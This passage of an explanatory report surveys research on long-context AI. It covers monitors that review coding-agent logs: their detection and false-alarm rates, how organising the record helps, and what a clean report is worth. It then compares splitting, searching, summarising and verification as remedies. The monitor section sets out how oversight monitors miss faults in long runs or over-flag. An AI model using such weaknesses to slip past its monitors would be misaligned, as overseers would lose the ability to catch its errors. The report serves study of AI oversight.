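2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each of which connects a user's request to the agent's actions and its response.
3. It groups related behaviours by task, and adds links between tasks where the record supports them.
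4. It labels the latest task as current and the rest as history, and gives this arrangement to the monitor.

In the pump database, the dropped entries would then appear next to the manager's request to convert the whole log, even if a hundred pages of tool output separated them in the original.

On the longest third of the real sessions, the graph raised the average share of correct citations by 10.8 percentage points, to about 53 percent, and all three monitors improved. Results were mixed in the two shorter thirds, and two monitors each did worse in one of them. This fits the idea that organisation helps more when there is more to search through, but the groups are too small to establish it.

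Organising the record only partly can be worse than leaving it raw. When Sun and colleagues removed either the grouping into behaviours or the grouping by task, the monitors' evidence for their findings was weaker than with the raw record in five of six tests on real sessions.

Li and colleagues found a much larger gain from a different structure, a tree that separates the steps where a coding agent only inspected something from those where it changed something. The step that dropped the entries would count as a change, while most of the steps around it would count as inspection. Three models from 2025 identified the faulty steps with F1 scores of 16 to 19 percent when given raw logs, and 46 to 48 percent when using this system, called CodeTracer.

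The tree also gave GPT-5 less to read, cutting its token use from about 58,000 to 31,000. That may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it, because a lighter version of the system cut GPT-5's tokens by about a quarter and barely changed its score.

Deng and colleagues used DeFA to test the effect of organisation more cleanly, by keeping the evidence the same and removing only the links between steps. The model still received every candidate step in full, but not how one error led to another. Its accuracy at identifying the exact faulty step on Who&When fell from 52.7 to 40.2 percent. So a monitor can be given the faulty step and still choose the wrong one because it lacks information about what that step led to.

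### False accusations

A monitor can also report a problem that does not exist. Models sometimes invent answers when asked about something a document does not contain, and asking a monitor to name the faulty step is a question of this kind if the agent did nothing wrong. An invented fault wastes a person's time, and a person who trusts the monitor more than the agent may undo correct work.

Most of these benchmarks can't measure false accusations. Every trajectory in Who&When ended in failure, and Xia and colleagues told the model to pick an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. In the main FeedbackTrace test, the model is told that every session contains a decision worth reporting.

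Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 50 cases from each part that called for a report and 50 that did not. With the original material from real sessions, the three monitors barely distinguished between the two groups. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90 percent of the sessions that called for one and 88 percent of those that didn't. Kimi K3 did so in 50 and 40 percent, and GLM-5.3 in 46 and 36 percent.

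The monitors did better when they compared code with a document. In SpecGAP, for example, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 70 percent of the cases that warranted one and in 24 percent of those that didn't. This may be because the document states what the software should do, whereas in a real session the monitor has to work out what the user would object to.

### Human reviewers on the same records

People have reviewed many of these records, but mostly to produce the answer key. For FeedbackTrace, two reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. They had also read the user's later objection, which the monitors were not given, so the 93 percent agreement does not show how well people would do the monitors' task.

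The annotators for *CodeTracer* had the correct solution and could run the software to check what had happened. When two people annotated the same run separately, their agreement on the decisive step had a kappa of 0.73. Qi and colleagues had three people annotate each trajectory in their new dataset. Agreement was 0.91 on customer service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming tasks, which averaged 120. The two kinds of task differ in more than length, but people evidently also find it hard to agree on the decisive step in a long programming run.

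These figures suggest that some of the models' wrong answers on long programming runs are steps that a reasonable person might have chosen. None of the figures measures how well a person does with only the monitor's input, so the manager can't use them to judge whether an engineer would do better than the monitor.

### What a clean report is worth

Most of the time, the manager hopes to read that the monitor found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that contain a serious problem, d the share of those problems that the monitor detects, and f the share of sound runs in which it raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the probability that the run contains a problem anyway is

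R = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 2 percent of runs contain a serious problem and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor detects 95 percent of problems, a run it reports as clean still has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. If it detects 60 percent, the chance is about 0.8 percent, eight times as high. The clean report is worded the same in both cases, so the manager can't tell from it how high the risk is.

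Real monitors do raise false alarms. The next table combines the same assumed 2 percent with the detection and false-alarm rates that Sun and colleagues measured on real sessions. All figures are in percent.

| Monitor and input | Problems detected | False alarms | Risk after a clean report | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original | 90 | 88 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 94 | 84 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
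| Kimi K3, original | 50 | 40 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3, graph | 58 | 30 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| GLM-5.3, original | 46 | 36 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.3, graph | 54 | 16 | 1.1 | 6.4 |

Without the graph, a clean report from any of the three lowers the risk only from 2 to 1.7 percent. Luna's detection rate is 90 percent only because it raises an alarm about nearly everything. With the graph, Luna's clean reports lower the risk the most of the six, but Luna would issue only about 160 of them per 1,000 runs and send the other 840 runs to a person.

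GLM-5.3 with the graph is more practical. In 1,000 runs with 20 problems, it would flag about 168 runs. The manager would find 11 of the problems by reading those runs and miss the other nine. These estimates are rough because each rate comes from only 50 sessions and the monitors used little or no reasoning.

Length can make a clean report less reliable in two ways. The monitor may detect fewer problems in a longer run, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to cause one. If a 50-step run has a 2 percent chance of a serious problem and every stretch of work is equally risky, a 500-step run has a chance of

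1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent.

A clean report from a monitor that detects 95 percent of problems and raises no false alarms would then leave a 1.1 percent risk of a missed problem. If detection has also fallen to 60 percent, the risk is 8.2 percent. That is about 80 times the 0.1 percent risk on the short runs where a manager got used to trusting clean reports. The drop in detection is an assumption, since Sun and colleagues did not break down their detection rates by length.

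A report that an agent's log contains problems is much easier to check than a report that there are none. TrajDebug keeps a finding only if it can quote both the agent's mistake and the instruction or result that the mistake contradicts. If a monitor cites step 31 and the manager's request to convert the whole log, the manager can compare the two in a minute.

To judge how far to trust a clean report, the manager needs the monitor's detection rate on runs of the relevant length. The manager can estimate it by planting known faults in copies of finished runs, much as SilentSwap plants changes in code, and counting how many the monitor reports. Testing the monitor on unaltered runs that an engineer has checked would give the false-alarm rate. Fifty planted faults give only a rough estimate, since a monitor that catches 47 of them could have a true detection rate from about 84 to 98 percent.

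Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Using GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the exact step where the error occurred in 80.3 percent of trajectories from Who&When Pro, where researchers had inserted the errors, compared with 52.7 percent in the original Who&When. The two sets also differ in other ways, including the agents and run lengths, but a manager should treat a detection rate from planted faults as optimistic.

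## Trials of remedies: splitting, searching, summarising and checking

The manager can have a model read the pump log in pieces, search it for the relevant pages, or carry a running summary forward, instead of relying on a single reading of the whole log. A second pass can also check the answer against the log. Each method removes some errors and adds others, and in a few trials the models did worse than with one full reading.

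### Splitting

Splitting has three steps:

1. A program cuts the input into pieces.
2. A model reads each piece by itself and answers a question about it.
3. A model or an ordinary program merges the answers.

A program could count pump 7's trips by cutting the 300 pages into 50 six-page pieces, having the model list the trips in each piece, and adding them up. The model would read no more than about 4,000 tokens at a time.

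Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the outcome as a product. If a perfect answer scores 1, the score after splitting is

S = S_cut × S_merge × S_read.

S_cut is the highest score possible if the model answers perfectly about each separate piece. S_merge is the share of that score left after merging, and S_read is the share left after the model's mistakes in reading the pieces. The overall score, S, is the product of the three, so if each is 0.95, S is 0.86. Splitting therefore helps only when the improvement from reading shorter pieces is greater than the loss from cutting and merging.

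A bad plan for merging can lose the answer even when the model reads every piece correctly. Suppose the model must find the second smallest number in a list that has been split into two pieces, one containing 3, 5 and 90 and the other 4, 41 and 60. If it reports only the second smallest number in each piece, it returns 5 and 41 and leaves out the right answer, 4. It has to report the two smallest numbers from each piece. Xu and colleagues had another model rewrite the instructions in this way, which raised scores.

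Splitting the input into parts was tested on inputs of 128,000 tokens with models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It helped with finding numbers, answering questions about long texts and writing summaries, but made little difference to simple lookups. It failed when the model had to work out the name of a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread over the whole dialogue.

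The pump log has this problem too. If two related entries are s pages apart and each piece is c pages long, the chance that a cut falls between them is s/c, reaching 1 when s equals c. With six-page pieces, a cut would separate a trip from a voltage dip on the next page one time in six, and would always separate it from a warning ten pages earlier. Overlapping the pieces by a page would keep the trip with the dip, but not with the warning. Xu and colleagues tried an overlap of 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B and found mixed, mostly marginal benefits.

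Splitting also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. Suppose that the model reads each of the 50 pieces to see whether it records a generator test, and wrongly reports one in 1 percent of pieces. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5 percent.

A model that invents a generator test in 10 percent of full readings would do much better. Splitting would match it only if the false-alarm rate per piece were about 0.2 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm is lower if errors cluster, for instance because the same phrase misleads the model wherever it occurs. The manager can also check each reported test quickly, since the report identifies the six pages to read.

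### Splitting by program

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a newer method in which the model determines how to split the input. The method stores the input outside the context window and at first gives the model little more than the input's length and a way to access it. The model then writes a program that splits the input, sends the pieces to other model calls and saves their answers, so ordinary code can do the counting.

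They compared this with other methods using GPT-5 (scores in percent):

| Method | Research questions, 6M–11M tokens | Counting labels, 131K | Finding pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Splitting by program | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The counting questions come from OOLONG-synth, and splitting got six more of the 50 right than a single reading did. The last task asks which pairs of items meet some condition, so the model has to compare nearly every item with every other. Splitting had a very large advantage on that task, although it has only 20 questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to summarising, because a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, wrote the summaries.

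A small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), was less encouraging. It tested two open models with 20 questions per test. Splitting lowered Kimi K2's counting score from 86.6 percent with one reading to 60.0 percent. On a plain needle test, splitting lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score from 100 to 85 percent, a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's counting score rose from 0 to 42.1 percent, but this is weak evidence that it read any better, because Wang notes that in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers and given them in the wrong format.

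When Wang let each model call split its piece of the text again, DeepSeek's needle score fell to 70 percent. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it once answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from its training. The average time per question on that test rose from 3.6 seconds with a single reading to 344.5 seconds with the repeated splitting.

### Searching

Retrieval-augmented generation and the video systems that zoom in on promising frames are both based on searching. The largest recent trial on text, Nvidia's *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), compared short contexts with full ones on 13 benchmarks.

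For the seven benchmarks with long inputs, the researchers saved each input as one or more files and gave the model standard search commands. The model looked for a name or phrase, read a few thousand characters around each match, and tried other words if it found nothing. If its working history grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there. The table compares results, in percent, with the full input and with searching. The model's context limit while searching was 48,000 tokens for the plain needle test and 16,000 for the others.

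| Benchmark | Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Multiple-choice questions on documents, code and dialogue | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG | Questions across several reports, cases or papers | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over sets of real documents | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| Counting-Stars | Recovering 32 scattered numbers | 98.5 → 99.7 | 99.3 → 99.7 |
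| Plain needle test | Finding one planted fact | 60.0 → 100.0 | 80.0 → 100.0 |
| RULER | Needles, variable tracking, word counts | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| BABILong | Reasoning over facts hidden in books | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |

The last three rows exaggerate the benefit, at least for Opus 4.5. Its window of 200,000 tokens was too small for the RULER inputs, which were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, and for some inputs in the other two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 percent on plain needles is surprising because the model accepts about a million tokens. However, the researchers' cost estimates assume a limit of 272,000 tokens for that model, and the same limit may have applied in the test. If the needle test used five lengths equally often, scores of exactly 60 and 80 percent would mean that Opus failed every trial at two lengths and GPT failed every trial at one.

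AA-LCR is a fairer test because its inputs average about 100,000 tokens. Opus gained 19 points there and GPT only one. But Opus wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question when it had the full input and about 3,000 when it searched, so part of its gain may come from working through the problem at greater length. The LongBench v2 result may not compare searching with full reading, because the models in the full-input condition took in an average of only 18,000 to 35,000 tokens of new input per question, although some documents run to two million words.

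Counting-Stars is the best evidence for a question like the one about pump 7. All its inputs fit in both models' context windows, and the models wrote less when they searched. With searching, Opus recovered every number on 81.2 percent of questions, up from 65.1, and GPT did so on 81.2 percent, up from 76.6. However, the numbers carry a marker that makes them easy to search for. If the crew wrote "tripped" in some log entries and "cut out again" in others, a search for "trip" would miss the second kind.

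Good results also depend on the search returning the right passages. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) tested this with 180 questions about which of four responses best suits a user. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 15.6 points higher when given only the relevant parts of the user's past conversation than when given all of it. When an actual relevance filter chose the parts, keeping about 5 percent of the text, the models only matched their scores with the full history. A search can also do much worse, as it did with the Treasury statements.

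Searching typically fails by missing what nobody thought to ask about. A search for pump 7's trips, for example, would not return the entries on voltage dips. If a search for "generator" returns nothing, that is some evidence that the log has no entry about one, but the crew may have called it the standby set.

### Summarising

Agents that work for hours fill their context windows with their own history. In context compaction, a model summarises this history when it reaches a set length so that the agent can continue. The agent's new context contains the task, the summary and perhaps the latest messages, so the next summary is partly a summary of the last one.

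Summarising necessarily loses information. *KVMem* (2026) argues that because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can produce the same summary, and an agent that has only the summary cannot then answer a question whose answer differs between them. For example, two versions of the pump log might differ only in who signed one repair, and a summary that leaves out signatures would be identical for both. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to drop exact values, edge cases and exceptions first, and maintenance logs are kept largely to record these details.

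Each further compaction loses more detail. If each one has a 95 percent chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has about a 60 percent chance of remaining after ten compactions. In practice, the chance varies greatly between details, because the model keeps those it predicts it will need.

Belcak and colleagues measured the effect on six benchmarks in which agents fix software, use a command line, look things up, or help simulated customers. These are some of the scores, in percent, with the full history and with different limits on the context:

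| Model and task | Full history | 48K | 32K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software faults | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| Opus 4.5, research questions (FRAMES) | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, research questions | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next, software faults | 53.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 | 3.6 |

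Across all six benchmarks, Opus lost at most 3.7 points and GPT at most 3.3, and both sometimes gained. But on FRAMES, both models lost accuracy at every limit. Its questions require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, so a summary that drops one fact can make the answer wrong. Qwen3 Coder Next, an open model, almost stopped solving tasks at the tightest limit because it wrote so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

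Most of these tasks were too short to be a hard test of compaction. With the full history, the median software task took Opus about 32,000 tokens and GPT about 18,000, so at the 48,000-token limit most runs never needed a summary. The average scores are encouraging for tasks of that size, but they include many runs that lost no information because the agent never summarised.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found a larger loss from summarising. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 168 tasks in simulated apps, three times each. It succeeded in 84.1 percent of runs with its full history and 76.8 percent with summaries. The share of tasks it completed all three times fell from 78.6 to 64.3 percent. With summaries it also took an average of 18.6 steps, up from 12.1, which suggests that it had to repeat some of its work.

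### What summaries keep and what they invent

Recent models can keep facts through many compactions. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *CTXAgent*, planted facts in working sessions of 35 to 212 turns and later had the agent answer from memory. Some facts were statements by the user, and others were values in a file that the researchers deleted after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, run in several agent programs, lost only one planted fact in all the sessions. In the longest session, one agent compacted its history eleven times.

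This is strong evidence against a fixed loss at every compaction. But a planted fact in the middle of programming exercises, unlike the signature on one routine repair, probably stands out as worth keeping, much as Kamradt's sandwich stood out among essays. Some agents in the study also compacted rarely or never, so not every fact had to survive a summary. Busch and colleagues cite another study in which secondary instructions survived compaction only about 17 percent of the time.

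Summaries can also contain things that never happened. Min and Chen used a judge model to check 26,881 entries from 667 summaries against the results the agent had received and the previous summary. The judge found no source for 17.9 percent of the entries. The rate was 3.4 percent for exact details such as names and numbers, and 67.7 percent for lists of work still to do. Plans naturally have no source, so many of these entries were presumably harmless. These percentages are upper limits, because the judge tends to flag too much.

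Some summaries introduced errors that the agent then acted on. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in a summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the results and three contradicted them. After compaction, the agent can't tell a recorded fact from a guess by the model that wrote the summary.

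### Keeping the original within reach

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction in Codex, its coding agent, can lose details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes from one context window to the next without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary. Earlier windows stay searchable, so the agent can find a test result that it left out of its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI published no measurement of how much detail it saves.

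Belcak and colleagues propose the same solution and illustrate it with coin tosses. An agent that keeps only a short summary of thousands of tosses can't later report the outcome of any given toss, but it can look the outcome up if it saved every toss in a file.

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a second Nvidia team (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind, which archived the originals and let models choose when and what to summarise. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56 percent of 90 questions about US government finances correctly, compared with 21 percent when the program summarised automatically. The gain shrank at higher limits. Because the models also chose the timing and content of the summaries, the gain can't be attributed to the archive alone.

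The models did not open the archive often. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to it after at least 19 percent of its compactions, Kimi K3 after 7 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted its history in only 4 percent of tasks. To recover a detail missing from its summary, an agent has to search the archive, and it has little reason to do so if the summary gives no hint that the detail exists.

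### Checking against the source

A verifier checks a finished answer by looking in the source for support for each claim. Small verifiers are fast enough to check every answer before a user sees it, but many can read only about 8,000 tokens. If the contract clause that supports a claim comes after that point, it is not in the verifier's input.

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (March 2026) presented a verifier that reads up to 32,000 tokens and labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. They tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports averaging 17,500 tokens, after adding invented passages to half of the answers. It flagged 55 percent of the invented material. A verifier limited to 8,000 tokens had to truncate 95 percent of the inputs and flagged only 6 percent of the invented material.

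The longer verifier still missed 45 percent of the invented material. Its F1 score of 0.50, combined with its recall of 55 percent, implies that slightly more than half of what it flagged was supported. Distance may be part of the reason, because in a separate test the underlying model retrieved information reliably over distances of up to about 2,000 tokens and poorly beyond 4,000. A verifier that reads a long document can have the same weakness as the model it checks.

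The pump log is at least three times as long as this verifier can handle. Cutting it into pieces would not work well, because a true claim lacks support in every piece except the one with the evidence, and some claims need evidence from two pieces. It would be easier to have the model cite a page for each claim and give the verifier only that page.

### Requiring exact quotations

A stricter method is to make the model quote a supporting passage word for word for every claim. An ordinary program then searches the source for that passage. Unlike a model's, the program's accuracy does not fall as the source grows longer.

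Using a program to check that each quotation appears in the source catches many fabrications. If the model invents a generator test on 14 June 2022 and a log entry to go with it, the program finds no such entry and rejects the claim. But if the model supports the claim with a real entry about a load test on a pump, the quotation passes. A person or a model therefore still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, but has only a line or two to read. This judgement can also catch a misattribution if the quotation includes the pump number.

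The check can't detect an omission, because it examines only what the answer contains. If the model lists 19 of pump 7's 23 trips and quotes a genuine entry for each, all 19 pass, and nothing triggers a search for the other four. The point holds for any check that only deletes claims. Let T be the set of relevant details in the log, A the set of claims in the answer, and A′ the claims left after checking. Since A′ is part of A,

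|A′ ∩ T| ≤ |A ∩ T|.

The check never adds relevant details to the answer, and it removes some if it rejects a true claim, for example because the model changed a word while copying. Min and Chen's remedy for unsupported summary entries raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 points, but it can only delete entries, so it also can't restore a detail that the summary left out.

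A program could look for the missing trips by listing every log line that mentions both "pump 7" and "trip" and comparing the list with the answer. Like any search, it would miss entries with unusual wording.

The table matches each remedy to the errors it reduces and the errors it adds.

| Remedy | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Omissions and miscounts when the answer depends on many separate entries | False alarms that accumulate over the pieces, lost connections between pieces, mistakes in merging |
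| Searching | Missed facts and distraction by irrelevant text | Omission of whatever the query does not match, misattribution when the search returns a lookalike |
| Summarising | Failures caused by a full context window | Loss of details, unsupported entries that an agent treats as facts |
| Summarising with a searchable archive | The same failures, and some of the loss of details | Omission of archived details that the agent does not think to look up |
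| Checking claims with a verifier | Fabrication and some misattribution | Omission of true claims that the verifier rejects |
| Requiring exact quotations | Fabrication, and misattribution if someone compares the quotation with the claim | Omission of true claims that the model miscopies or that no single passage states |
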